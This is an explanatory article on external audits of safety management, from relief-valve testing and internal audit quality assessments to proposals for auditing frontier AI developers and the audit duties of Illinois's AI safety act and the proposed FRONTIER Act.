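# External assessment and third-party audit of safety management, from high-risk industries to frontier AI developers

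## What external assessment of safety management means

In an external assessment of safety management, people from outside an organisation examine how it manages the risk of serious accidents. Airlines, shipping companies, nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and offshore oil producers all undergo it in some form. Assessors look more at whether the company has a dependable way of finding hazards, controlling them and noticing when a control has stopped working than at whether a particular aircraft or reactor is safe today.

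Some researchers want the same kind of examination for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The practice is new in AI, and much of its vocabulary comes from the older industries.

### A safety management system at one plant

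In a chemical plant, for example, a reaction builds up pressure in a heated vessel, which could burst if the cooling fails. The engineers record this as a hazard and, as a control, fit a relief valve that opens by itself at a set pressure and releases the contents to a safe place. Valves stick and corrode, so a plant rule requires technicians to remove each relief valve once a year and test it on a bench. A planner checks every month that no test is overdue. When a valve fails, someone repairs it, asks why it failed and, if the cause could recur, changes the rule or the design.

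That loop, together with the people, documents and authority that keep it going, is a safety management system. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards federation ISO, defines a management system more generally as a set of interacting elements that an organisation uses to establish policies and objectives, and processes to achieve those objectives. The definition doesn't specify how demanding the objectives must be, so a plant with weak safety objectives can still have a management system.

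### Conformance, adequacy and effectiveness

Suppose a plant has 40 relief valves and its own rule requires each to be tested every twelve months. An auditor draws ten test records at random. Nine show a test within the past twelve months, and one shows a gap of fourteen months, so the plant has not followed its rule for that valve. The auditor is checking conformance, or conformity in ISO's wording, which is whether the organisation does what the criteria require.

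A plant can conform to its rule even when the rule is inadequate. If the reaction leaves a gum that clogs a valve within four months, technicians could test all 40 valves on time every year and each vessel would still have no working protection for eight months out of twelve.

Effectiveness concerns what happens in the plant itself, such as whether the valves open when the pressure rises and whether that lowers the risk. If a technician puts a valve back after a flawless bench test but forgets to reopen the shut-off valve beneath it, the record is in order and yearly testing is frequent enough for this valve, but the vessel has no protection. ISO's definition of effectiveness is weaker than this. It covers only how far an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so a plant that planned for too little could satisfy it.

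Auditors also distinguish a control's design from its operation. The relief valve's design includes its size, its set pressure and the written test procedure. Its operation is what the valve and the technicians do over time. The forgotten shut-off valve is a failure of operation. If the relief valve is too small for the worst reaction, the design is at fault, because the vessel will burst even if the valve opens when it should.

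A clerk can check the dates on test records in an afternoon, but judging whether a yearly interval is short enough requires an engineer who knows the chemistry. Effectiveness is even harder to establish, because the pressure may not reach the valve's set point for years, and a lack of accidents in that time is little evidence that the valve would work.

Aviation regulators make a similar distinction in their working papers. Assessors use the *SMS Evaluation Tool* (2019), a checklist from the Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG), to judge whether each element of a company's safety management system is present, suitable, operating or effective. An element is present if the company has documented it, suitable if it fits the company's size, complexity and inherent risk, and operating if people use it and it produces an output. The group wrote the tool to support a shift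 from checking only compliance towards overseeing how the system performs. Australia's regulator, CASA, has its own version, the *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool and Guidance*.

### Audits and related kinds of check

ISO defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" in which someone obtains objective evidence and judges how far it meets the audit criteria. The criteria are requirements set by a law, a published standard, a contract or the organisation's own procedures. Evidence means records, statements of fact and other information that the auditor can verify. ISO calls every result of comparing the evidence with the criteria a finding, whether good or bad, but the word is also used more narrowly to mean a documented gap, such as the valve that went fourteen months without a test.

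Auditors have limited time and money, so they check only a sample of records and can miss problems. If one of the 40 valves were overdue, a random sample of ten records would miss it three times in four. If four valves were overdue, the sample would still miss all of them about three times in ten.

Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relation to the organisation. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, the auditor has an interest in the organisation, as a customer does when checking a supplier. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent body, such as a certification company or a government regulator. ISO counts audits done on an organisation's behalf as first-party, so a plant's internal audits are still first-party when it hires an outside consultant to run them.

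Several other activities look like audits from a distance.

| Activity | What happens | At the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Someone measures how one item behaves | A technician records the pressure at which a valve opens |
| Inspection | Someone examines an item or a place and judges its condition | An inspector looks over the vessel for corrosion |
| Audit | An auditor compares evidence with criteria | An auditor checks whether the plant tests its valves and deals with failures |
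| Certification | An independent body attests that something meets a standard | A certification company issues a certificate after its audit |
| Accreditation | An authorised body recognises an assessor as competent and impartial | A national board approves the certification company |
| Peer review | Practitioners from similar organisations examine and advise | Engineers from other plants visit and recommend changes |

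An inspector may find a leaking valve, which can be replaced the same day, while an auditor tries to find out why the plant had not found the leak itself. Certification is a statement that may follow an audit, though many audits end without one. Accreditation applies to the assessors. ISO/IEC (2020), the field's standard vocabulary, uses the term for bodies that test, inspect and certify.

Peer review has less formal requirements for independence, but it often draws on more practical knowledge because the visiting engineers know the work first-hand. They may also share the professional habits of the people they review. FNCA's *Self-Assessment / Peer Review* is a template that operators of nuclear facilities can use to assess themselves and that visiting teams from other organisations can use to review them.

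### The three lines, and where the outsider stands

Most checking in a large company happens long before an outsider arrives. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, divides responsibility for it into three "lines", which are roles rather than departments. The first line is the operating managers, who run the process and own its risks. The second line is the risk and compliance staff. At the plant, a process safety engineer in this role drafts the testing rules, watches for overdue tests and challenges the plant manager. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board, has free access to people and data, and takes no part in management decisions. Internal auditors also decline to give assurance on activities they are, or recently were, responsible for.

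In the IIA's view, risk and compliance staff are never fully independent of management, even if they have their own reporting line to the board, because their advice and monitoring form part of management's decisions. The IIA issued a new text of its Three Lines Model in July 2026. The new text keeps the model's core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

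Outside assessors are not part of any of the three lines. The IIA says they are brought in to satisfy laws and regulators that protect other people's interests, or because managers or the board want assurance beyond what the company's own staff provide. Assurance here means a statement, made after comparing how an organisation manages its risks with criteria, that is meant to raise people's confidence in that management. Internal auditors are independent of management, but the company still employs them, so a neighbour of the plant has little reason to take their word. Their profession's standards also require internal auditors to undergo outside review at least every five years.

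The numbering invites confusion. The internal audit function is the third line, yet its audits are first-party audits.

### The safety programme of an AI developer

A frontier AI developer deals with different hazards than an industrial plant, but much of the work of assessing its safety management is similar. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, outlines the usual sequence. It describes approaches that member companies use or have considered, so it doesn't show that any particular company follows them.

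The developer first publishes a safety framework, in which it names the severe risks it tests for and commits to certain actions. One such risk is that a model substantially helps someone build a chemical or biological weapon. For each risk, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must act. Staff test new models against these thresholds. If a model crosses one, the developer trains it to refuse certain requests, filters what users send and receive, and protects the model more tightly against theft. Staff then test these safeguards and judge the remaining risk. The release decision depends on whether that risk is acceptable, given how the developer plans to deploy the model. The developer sets out its evidence and reasoning in a risk report.

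The plant's engineers can calculate the pressure at which their vessel will burst. An AI developer often learns what a model can do only after training it, and has to look for the hazard again in each new model. The tests are also proxies for the harm. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a pathogen test that might measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. A plant has no real equivalent of this problem, since a bench test measures the relevant pressure directly.

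The same distinctions apply to an AI developer. Suppose it has promised to run its biological tests before every release and to filter dangerous requests. Conformance concerns whether it ran the tests on the version it released. Adequacy concerns whether the test threshold would catch a dangerous model in time. Effectiveness depends on whether the filter stops determined users. If an engineer has left the filter switched off in one product, the safeguard exists on paper but isn't operating, as with the closed shut-off valve.

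The three lines also apply to AI developers. Teams that train and sell models belong to the first line. Staff who set thresholds, run safety tests and challenge release decisions mostly do second-line work, so by the IIA's reasoning they cannot provide independent assurance about the programme, however skilled they are.

### Auditing the organisation and testing the model

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation behind it, which is broader than the usual sense in AI of testing a model. They use "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as the amount of computing power used in training, and "assessment" for either activity or both. They define an audit as a systematic assessment that gives assurance about stated claims or compliance with standards. Their definition of a frontier AI audit also requires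 deep access to information that the company does not publish.

Most outside assessments of AI fall short of that. They rely on public information and on products anyone can use. Those that go further tend to focus on the model and its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum explicitly leaves broader auditing practices out of its account of third-party work. Within those limits, its members ask outsiders to confirm the developer's own tests, to try different methods such as deliberate attacks on the safeguards, or to supply expertise the company lacks.

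Suppose an outside laboratory tests a model two weeks before release and finds no dangerous ability. The laboratory still does not know whether the company went on training the model afterwards, whether anyone with authority read the results, or whether a thief could copy the model from the company's servers. It also knows nothing about a more capable model that only the company's own staff use. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge the whole by one component. In their account, risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

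Their argument is sound as far as it goes, but it rests more on reasoning and comparison with other industries than on measured results from AI audits. Many of them also work for organisations that assess AI systems. By contrast, pre-release model tests by the British and American government institutes have already found problems that developers then fixed, according to the same paper. An auditor who read every procedure but never tested a safeguard would be like someone who reads valve records but never visits the test bench. An audit of the organisation therefore needs to include model tests in its evidence, and the auditor also needs to ask who ordered them, which version was tested, and what the company did with the results.

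How much trust an assessment deserves depends on the assessors' access and the work they did, which is why Brundage and colleagues propose graded assurance levels. They also warn that a conclusion that was correct when made can mislead within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems.

### The steps of an assessment

An external assessment follows roughly the same order whether it covers a plant or an AI developer. The later steps below broadly match the sequence in ISO's guidelines.

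1. Someone with the authority or the interest to ask for an assessment does so: a regulator, a customer, the company's board. The parties settle its scope, meaning which sites, activities and period it covers.
2. They choose the criteria. For the plant this might be a national standard together with its own testing rules; for an AI developer it might be little more than its own safety framework.
3. They find an assessor who understands both auditing and the technology, and who may need a licence or accreditation.
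4. The assessor's ties to the company come under scrutiny, including who pays, who worked for whom, and who can end the contract.
5. The team gathers evidence. It first reads documents and draws up a plan, then holds an opening meeting, interviews staff, watches work, samples records and verifies what people have told it.
6. The team compares the evidence with the criteria, grades the gaps by seriousness, presents them at a closing meeting and writes a report for those entitled to see it.
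7. The company looks for the cause of each fault and corrects it. The assessor, or someone else with the standing to do so, checks that the correction worked.

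## How internal audit functions are assessed from outside

The IIA's *Complete Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in force since 9 January 2025, contains the profession's rules for outside review of internal audit functions. It has five domains. Domain I states the purpose of internal auditing, and the other four cover ethics and professionalism, the board's oversight of the audit function, the management of the function, and the audits themselves. These four contain 15 principles, such as "maintain objectivity", which are divided into 52 standards, each with its own requirements.

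### The quality programme

Three of the 52 standards deal with the quality of the internal audit function's work, and the IIA's *Quality Assurance and Improvement Program (QAIP)* summarises them. Under Standard 8.3, the chief audit executive, who heads the function, must run a quality programme that covers everything the function does. At least once a year, the chief audit executive reports the findings from the internal part of the programme to the board and senior management.

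Standard 12.1 covers the internal part, which combines continuous monitoring with periodic self-assessments. In these, the function's own staff, or colleagues elsewhere in the organisation who know auditing, compare its practice with the Standards. The chief audit executive then draws up a plan with dates for closing the gaps. The results must be reported yearly, though the self-assessment itself need only be periodic. The *Auditor General 2025 Quality Assurance Review* (2025) from the City of Windsor, Canada, is a self-assessment of this kind. The function used the IIA's templates and rated itself "generally conforms". It did not survey the people it serves, but may do so in later rounds.

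Standard 8.4 requires a qualified, independent assessor or team to assess the internal audit function at least once every five years. At least one of them must be a Certified Internal Auditor, the IIA's own professional qualification. IIA Netherlands' *Scaling Guidelines, based on GIAS* (2024), a manual for Dutch assessors, reprints the requirements, including the board's duties. The board approves the plan for the assessment, including the assessors' competence and independence. It must receive the complete results directly from the assessor, because otherwise the person under review could control what the board reads. It also approves and follows up the plan for correcting any deficiencies.

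Two organisations are not allowed to assess each other, since each could give a favourable report in return for one. According to IIA-Australia's *Selecting an External Quality Assessment (EQA) Assessor* (2025), three or more organisations that take turns as assessor may count as independent.

### Full assessment or validated self-assessment

A function can meet Standard 8.4 by commissioning an outside team to do a full assessment, or by assessing itself and having an outsider validate the result. The IIA's *Self-Assessment with Independent Validation*, a chapter from the manual for the previous standards, describes the second option. The function's own staff fill in the planning guides, go through the assessment programme, rate themselves and write the report. The outsider reads all this in advance, repeats a sample of the steps, interviews the main people involved and gives an opinion on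 the ratings.

A full external assessment and a validated self-assessment require the same basic work. The full assessment costs more in fees, but the self-assessment may take much more of the staff's own time. An outsider validating a self-assessment spends far less time on site and normally gives little attention to how the function compares with others. The IIA recognises that a full assessment may have a broader scope and perhaps a more robust process.

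Validators may also be too lenient, because they start from a verdict written by people with a stake in it and have to find reasons to disagree. The method offers some protection against this, since survey answers normally go straight to the validator, who may also open audit files that the staff did not pick and add a written dissent to the report. The chapter has no figures on how often validators dissent, so the size of the problem is unknown. The IIA seems to trust the method less, at least for its highest honour. It awards a "Quality Certification" to functions with the top overall rating, but not based on a validated self-assessment, according to IIA-Australia's *Quality Pre-Assessment* (2026).

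A rehearsal can also soften a full assessment. The same factsheet describes an early visit in which an assessor lists what the function must fix to get the top rating, leaving it time to make the changes. The audit committee, the part of the board that oversees auditing, generally doesn't see this first report. IIA-Australia says functions that rehearse are more likely to get a higher rating later, but it supports this only with comments from satisfied chief audit executives. The function may really improve between the two visits, which is good, but a committee that hasn't seen the first report can't tell what the function was like before it knew an assessment was coming.

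### One assessment from start to finish

In December 2025 a team from the IIA's assessment business examined the Office of the City Auditor in Edmonton, Canada. The IIA's *External Quality Assessment Report* (2026) describes the method and gives every rating. All four signatories are Certified Internal Auditors, and three were contractors.

Before an assessment starts, the chief audit executive discusses the plan with the board, and they agree on the assessment's scope with senior management. The Edmonton assessment covered the audit office's conformance with the 52 standards, and also its contribution to the city's governance and whether it met the expectations of the audit committee and senior managers. The office then prepared information for the assessors, who also received survey answers from its staff and the people it serves.

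The team did its main work by video in one week. It read the office's manual of policies and procedures and interviewed audit committee members, senior executives, the city's external auditors, and the City Auditor and their staff. It then reviewed the working papers, the notes and evidence behind an audit report, from a sample of finished audits. At this step an assessor can see whether the auditors follow the manual. The conclusions hold as of 19 December, and the report followed on 30 January.

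Of the 52 standards, the team rated 41 as fully conforming and 11 as generally conforming, one step lower. It rated ten of the 15 principles as fully achieved and five as generally achieved, so the overall result was "generally achieves". The report's one recommendation was to use a risk matrix with weighted factors, because senior executives didn't understand how the office chose what to audit. The office accepted this and promised to act by the end of 2026.

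That recommendation refers to three of the eleven standards that received the lower rating. The report describes no gap for the other eight, so an audit committee member would have to ask why, for example, staff competency fell short of the top rating. The IIA also warns that the ratings involve considerable judgement and that others could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

### The rating scale

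The assessors used a four-level scale from the IIA's 2024 assessment manual. Standards "conform" and principles are "achieved", but the levels correspond.

| Rating | One standard | One principle | The function overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | It meets every requirement and the standard's intent | It fully meets every standard under the principle, and the principle's intent | It fully achieves all 15 principles and the purpose of internal auditing |
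| General | It falls short on at least one requirement but achieves the intent | It falls short on at least one standard but achieves the intent | It falls short on at least one principle or part of Domain I but achieves the purpose |
| Partial | It falls short on at least one requirement, and the impact is significant enough for a partial rating against the intent | The same, for at least one standard | The same, for at least one principle or part of Domain I |
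| Non-conformance or non-achievement | It falls short on at least one requirement, and the impact is significant enough that it misses the intent | The same, for at least one standard | The same, for at least one principle |

An internal audit function rated "partial" overall may no longer state in its audit reports that it worked in conformance with the Standards. Yet the definitions separating "general" from "partial" are close to circular, because a rating is partial if a gap is significant enough to make it partial.

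The highest of the three ratings on the older scale was "generally conforms", which a function could receive even if it only partially conformed with some standards. UNICEF (2025) reported that its internal audit received this rating after an assessment in 2024. The new scale adds a higher rating, "full" conformance, which allows no shortfall on any of the 52 standards. A board that sees "generally" in two successive reports, one under each scale, may therefore not realize that it is now the second-best rating.

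Some assessors still use three levels. In late 2025, CIPFA, the British institute for public finance accountants, assessed the internal audit function of Rotherham council in northern England. In *External Quality Assessment of Conformance to the Global Internal Audit Standards*, Titley rated it "generally conforms", the highest classification CIPFA awards. Edmonton's rating has almost the same name and is based on the same standards, but it is not the highest on its scale.

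### How a few gaps lower the overall result

The IIA lets the assessor decide how individual ratings combine into an overall rating. In a September 2024 support note, it explained that falling short on one standard need not lead to an overall "partial". Two assessors could therefore give the same function different overall ratings.

The Dutch institute has tried to narrow that room. Its scaling guidelines have been mandatory for assessors in the Netherlands since January 2025, and people from seven assessing organisations helped to write them. Assessors score each requirement, combine these scores into a rating for each standard, combine the standards into principles, and finally combine the principles. Certain requirements and standards count as critical, which means that a poor score on one of them carries up to the next level whatever the others look like. For "full", everything must be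 in order. The rules for the other overall results are these:

| Overall result | Principles 1 to 12 (ethics, governance, management) | Principles 13 to 15 (the audits themselves) | All principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | At most 1 partial | At most 1 non-achievement, and then no partial | At most 2 partials, with no non-achievement |
| Partial | At most 2 partials and no non-achievement | At most 2 partials, or 1 non-achievement with 1 partial | At most 3 partials |
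| Non-achievement | 1 or more non-achievements | 3 partials, or 2 or more non-achievements | 4 or more partials |

Suppose the chemical company that owns the plant with the 40 relief valves has an internal audit function, and an assessor finds almost everything in order. However, the board approved the function's charter, the document that sets out its authority, but never approved some later changes to it. The assessor therefore scores the requirement for board approval of the charter as partial. Because that requirement is critical, Standard 6.2 also becomes partial. Standard 6.2 is itself critical, so Principle 6, on the function's authority, becomes partial too.

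With only this gap, the overall result is still "general". But the chief audit executive also told the board that the function was independent, without mentioning that he had recently run the company's compliance desk for three months. The yearly confirmation of independence is also critical, so a partial score on it makes Standard 7.1 partial, which in turn makes Principle 7 partial. Two of the first twelve principles are now partial, so the overall result drops to "partial", even though the function fully meets 50 of the 52 standards. If the board had never approved a charter and the assessor scored that requirement as non-conformance, this single failure would cause Standard 6.2 and then Principle 6 to fail, and the overall result would be "non-achievement".

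The rules are much less strict about the audits themselves. A function could fail Principle 14, on gathering evidence and drawing conclusions, and still be rated "general" if it met the other principles. The table works on an "apply or explain" basis, so an assessor who finds that result absurd can depart from it, but must explain why to the Dutch supervisory authority for these assessments.

Rotherham's assessment shows that the same findings can produce different overall ratings depending on how they are combined. Titley rated three standards as partial. The council had no formal agreement with the outside provider of its IT audits on matters such as data protection. Its head of internal audit was also a whistleblowing officer and ran the anti-fraud arrangements, which internal audit is supposed to audit. The auditors had also documented too little about value for money in their evaluation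 criteria. Titley rated two principles, confidentiality and independence, as partial but still gave an overall rating of "generally conforms". Under the Dutch table, those two principle ratings would give an overall rating of "partial". But if the Dutch rules are applied from the individual standards up, confidentiality is rated "general" because only one of its two standards fell short. Independence is then the only partial among the first twelve principles, and the overall rating is "general". The comparison is approximate because CIPFA's levels do not match the Dutch ones exactly.

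IIA Netherlands has other ways of keeping assessors consistent. The scoring of the audits themselves assumes a sample of four files from roughly the last six to eighteen months. If one file fails badly, the assessor finds out whether the problem was a one-off or structural, if necessary by checking the same point in more files. A gap that the function is still closing can't score above partial conformance until the work is finished. In the guidelines' examples for professional scepticism, basing findings on a single source without a cross-check counts as partial conformance, and failing to verify that information is accurate and complete counts as non-conformance.

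Four files is a small sample. If a function completed 40 audits in the period and did four of them badly, four files drawn at random would miss every bad one nearly two times in three. Uniform rules don't solve this problem, because two assessors who applied them consistently would miss the same things. The guidelines also include no measurements of how closely assessors agree, so for now they show little more than a sensible attempt at consistency.

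### Proposals for internal audit at AI developers

Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that frontier AI developers should have internal audit functions. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), he was among the first to argue that such a function could give assurance about organisational risks that model tests don't cover. He also expected friction with release schedules, a need for rare technical expertise, and difficulty staying independent inside a fast-moving company run by its founders.

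Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit. At the model level, auditors check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model really behaves and whether filters hold up against attack. This gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce specialists and goes out of date fastest. At the system level, auditors examine access controls, monitoring, incident response and protection against theft of the model, all of which change more slowly. Such an audit can show whether the company would notice someone getting around the safeguards, but not how often people succeed. At the governance level, auditors look at who decides on a release and what information they base the decision on.

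Governance audits are the cheapest and the easiest to satisfy on paper. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident procedures when attackers broke in through vulnerabilities it knew about but hadn't patched. They conclude that audits at each level need to be combined with audits at the others. They based their comparison on reasoning and on practice in other industries because they had no results from AI companies.

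Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. Employees know the systems and can see sensitive material without it leaving the company, while visible outsiders make the work more credible. Recruiting auditors from the safety team is more complicated because, under the Standards, an auditor's objectivity is presumed to be impaired for any activity they were responsible for in the previous twelve months. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of one major model release about every 110 days, so an engineer who had built a safeguard would have to wait through about three releases before auditing it.

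The profession's timetable looks slow at that pace, since five years, the longest interval between external quality assessments, would span sixteen or seventeen releases. Gomez and colleagues consider yearly internal audits suitable for governance and stable controls, and suggest more frequent ones for model-level work when, for example, a model has unexpectedly crossed a capability threshold. For unexpected events, they recommend short reviews that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks, but even those take around half the time between two releases.

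It is much less clear which developers already have such a function. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues described assurance at frontier developers as consisting mostly of outside tests of particular capabilities, along with security certificates. They saw little evidence that it covered company-wide governance or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. Their paper is about design and doesn't survey every developer, so some may have internal auditors they don't publicise. Internal audit is also standard at listed companies, so a developer owned by one, as Google DeepMind is by Alphabet, is probably subject to a corporate audit function. That function may focus on accounts and ordinary IT.

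A developer could show that it has an internal audit function covering safety by publishing a board-approved audit charter, naming a chief audit executive who reports to the board, and confirming that the audit plan includes the safety framework. A safety team wouldn't count as internal audit, because its work is mostly second-line.

### What a good rating would say about the models

If an outside team rated a developer's internal audit function "full", the board could rely on the auditors to report to it directly, have access to the people and data they need, and keep evidence for their conclusions. It could also rely on someone to check whether managers correct the faults. This would be useful at a company under pressure to release quickly, because bad news could reach the board without going through the managers responsible for the release.

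The rating is much weaker evidence about the models than about the audit function. The assessors in Edmonton read the auditors' working papers, and nobody expected them to inspect the city's services again. Assessors at an AI developer would similarly check whether the internal auditors had tested a safeguard properly, without testing it themselves. Even a well-run audit function may not prevent the release of an unsafe model. It may audit the wrong things, or audit the right things against a safety framework whose thresholds are too high. It may also find a serious fault and report it clearly to a board that releases the model anyway.

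Expertise is probably the weakest of these steps. Rotherham's function has no professionally qualified IT auditor, so it buys its IT audits from another provider, and a part-time member of staff, qualified by experience, reviews them. Titley rated the function as generally conforming to the standard on competency and only advised the council to consider training someone. The Standards let a function obtain skills it lacks, and the arrangement is reasonable for a borough council. At an AI developer, the function would depend on outsiders for the most important judgement, which is whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good. An assessor whose expertise is in auditing might not notice if that judgement was poor.

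Assessors also ask managers whether they are satisfied with the auditors, and in Edmonton the only recommendation came from executives' complaints about unclear planning. Managers at an AI developer may be satisfied because the auditors never get in the way. Titley had better evidence that auditors were willing to displease managers, since Rotherham's had issued "partial" and "no assurance" opinions. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be an audit report that delayed a release or made the company switch off a product until it had repaired the product's filter.

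The board would learn more from a bad rating than from a good one. If the assessment finds that the chief audit executive reports to the head of product, or that the auditors can't see test results for models used only by staff, the board should discount every reassuring audit report it has received, whatever the state of the models. To learn more from a good rating, the board could use its say over the assessment's scope to require that the sample of files include the latest audit of a major safeguard, and that the team include a specialist who can repeat part of the original test.

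## Deciding who must be assessed, on what scope and how often

An outside body, such as a regulator or a trade association that can expel its members, usually decides when the safety of a chemical plant, a ship or an AI model is assessed and what the assessment covers. This decision, called the mandate, also sets who must be assessed, who does the assessment, how often it happens and what a company loses if it fails or refuses. By contrast, a company's board has a say in when outsiders review its internal auditors and what they examine.

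### Mandates in five industries

| Regime | Who orders it | Who performs it | Scope | Interval | If the company fails or refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US process safety audit (chemicals) | Federal workplace regulator, OSHA | The employer, with at least one person who knows the process | Compliance with the process safety rule | At least every 3 years | Citation and fine |
| US offshore safety management audit | Federal offshore regulator, BSEE | A team led by an accredited outside firm | Every element of the safety management system | Within 2 years of starting, then every 3; yearly for Arctic exploratory drilling | Notice of noncompliance, fine, or loss of the right to operate |
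| ISM Code (shipping) | The ship's flag state, under the SOLAS treaty | The flag state or a classification society acting for it | The company's office and each ship | 5-year certificates, with yearly checks of the company and at least one mid-term check of the ship | No valid certificate, so the ship cannot lawfully trade |
| IOSA (airlines) | IATA, the airlines' association, as a condition of membership | Auditors working under IATA's programme | The airline's operational management and control | Every 2 years | Removal from the IOSA registry |
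| WANO peer review (nuclear) | The operators' world association | Engineers from other operators | How the plant is run | About every 4 years | Pressure from other members |
| INPO evaluation (US nuclear) | The American operators' own institute | Institute staff and visiting engineers | How the plant is run | Historically about every 2 years | A poor rating, which other chief executives see and which can raise insurance premiums |
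| OSART mission (nuclear) | The host government, by invitation | An international team led by the IAEA | Operational safety against IAEA standards | On request, with a follow-up visit about 18 months later | No formal penalty |

The chemical rule is the least strict about using outside auditors. As reprinted in DOE's *Compliance Audits* (2004), part of a US Energy Department handbook, it requires employers to certify at least every three years that they have evaluated their compliance, to verify that their procedures "are adequate and are being followed". A letter from OSHA (1995) to a chemical company quotes the same interval. The audit must cover adequacy as well as conformance, but an employee can do it. According to Primatech's *OSHA RFI*, OSHA asked for comments in December 2013 on requiring third parties instead, but employers can still use their own staff.

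The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule for plants whose accidents could harm people off site, and EPA's *How often must compliance audits be performed?* gives the same three-year interval. In 2017 the agency adopted a requirement for third-party audits after serious accidents, which it repealed in 2019 and restored in 2024. J. J. Keller's *Compliance audits* (2024) includes the restored clause. In March 2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider the 2024 rule. Both versions gave plants several years to comply, the second until May 2027, so no plant had yet been subject to the requirement by December 2026.

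The requirement survived in the offshore industry. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and killed eleven people, the American government required offshore operators to have safety management systems. At first a company's own qualified staff could audit them. A second rule put an accredited outside firm in charge of the audits. *Offshore* magazine's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates* reported on the start of that duty in June 2015. At that time, only one body was approved to accredit auditors, and it had accredited four firms.

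The current text, eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, is a compromise that requires the team leader to have no affiliation with the operator but allows the other members to come from the operator's staff, who know the rigs. The operator must send BSEE its audit plan at least 30 days before the audit, and BSEE may change the list of facilities. Without that power, a company could steer the auditors to its best-kept platforms. The audit report and a plan to correct the deficiencies are due within 60 days after the audit ends.

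Shipping and aviation rely more on the threat of financial loss. Port inspectors can detain a ship that lacks a valid safety management certificate, which costs its owner money every day. IATA can't ground an airline, but some airlines won't sell seats on a partner's flights unless the partner is on the IOSA registry. Nuclear peer reviews are formally weaker. A government doesn't have to invite an OSART team to a plant it suspects is badly run, so the missions may miss the plants that need them most. American operators face more pressure because their peers and their insurer both see their institute's ratings.

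### Illinois SB 315

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. The Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House voted 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to be audited. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. They must also have had revenue above $500 million, together with their affiliates, in the previous calendar year. The revenue test exempts small firms, but it would also exempt a company that trained the world's most capable model with investors' money and had little revenue.

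The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. From then on the developer must retain an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with one section of the act. That section requires the developer to:

- publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, among them its capability thresholds, its protection against theft of models and the risks from models that only its own staff use;
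- implement the framework and comply with it;
- review it at least once a year, and justify any material change in public within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising its risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played;
- send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule;
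- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must result from the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The audit does not cover the act's separate provisions on reporting incidents within 72 hours and protecting whistleblowers. An auditor must check that the framework deals with incidents, but need not check that the company reported a particular incident on time.

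The audit is a conformance audit, in which the auditor mainly determines whether the developer has "substantially complied". The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have the authority they need. A determined auditor could use that assessment to criticise a weak control, but the act doesn't require an opinion on whether the thresholds or safeguards are good enough.

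The Illinois act gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The audit provisions don't mention interviews or access to the models. An auditor could argue that test results are materials and that checking them requires a working model, but a developer could also argue that the audit covers only documents.

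The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also describe the method and the information reviewed, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Those officials may ask for access to the report, but still with redactions. The developer keeps the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

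A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. A million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for the audit duty, so publicity may matter more than the fine. The act has no separate penalty for ignoring the auditor's recommendations.

The first reports may take a while. Lawmakers moved the start date from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, and the act's requirements to have a framework and to have it audited now begin on the same day. An auditor hired that January would have almost no period of compliance to examine. The act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said small specialist firms and large accounting firms could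 already do the work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* treats the delay as time to build the expertise.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further. It divides developers into two tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. The lower tier's audit resembles the Illinois one, in places word for word. The upper tier would undergo both that audit and continuing assessment by a licensed "independent verification organisation".

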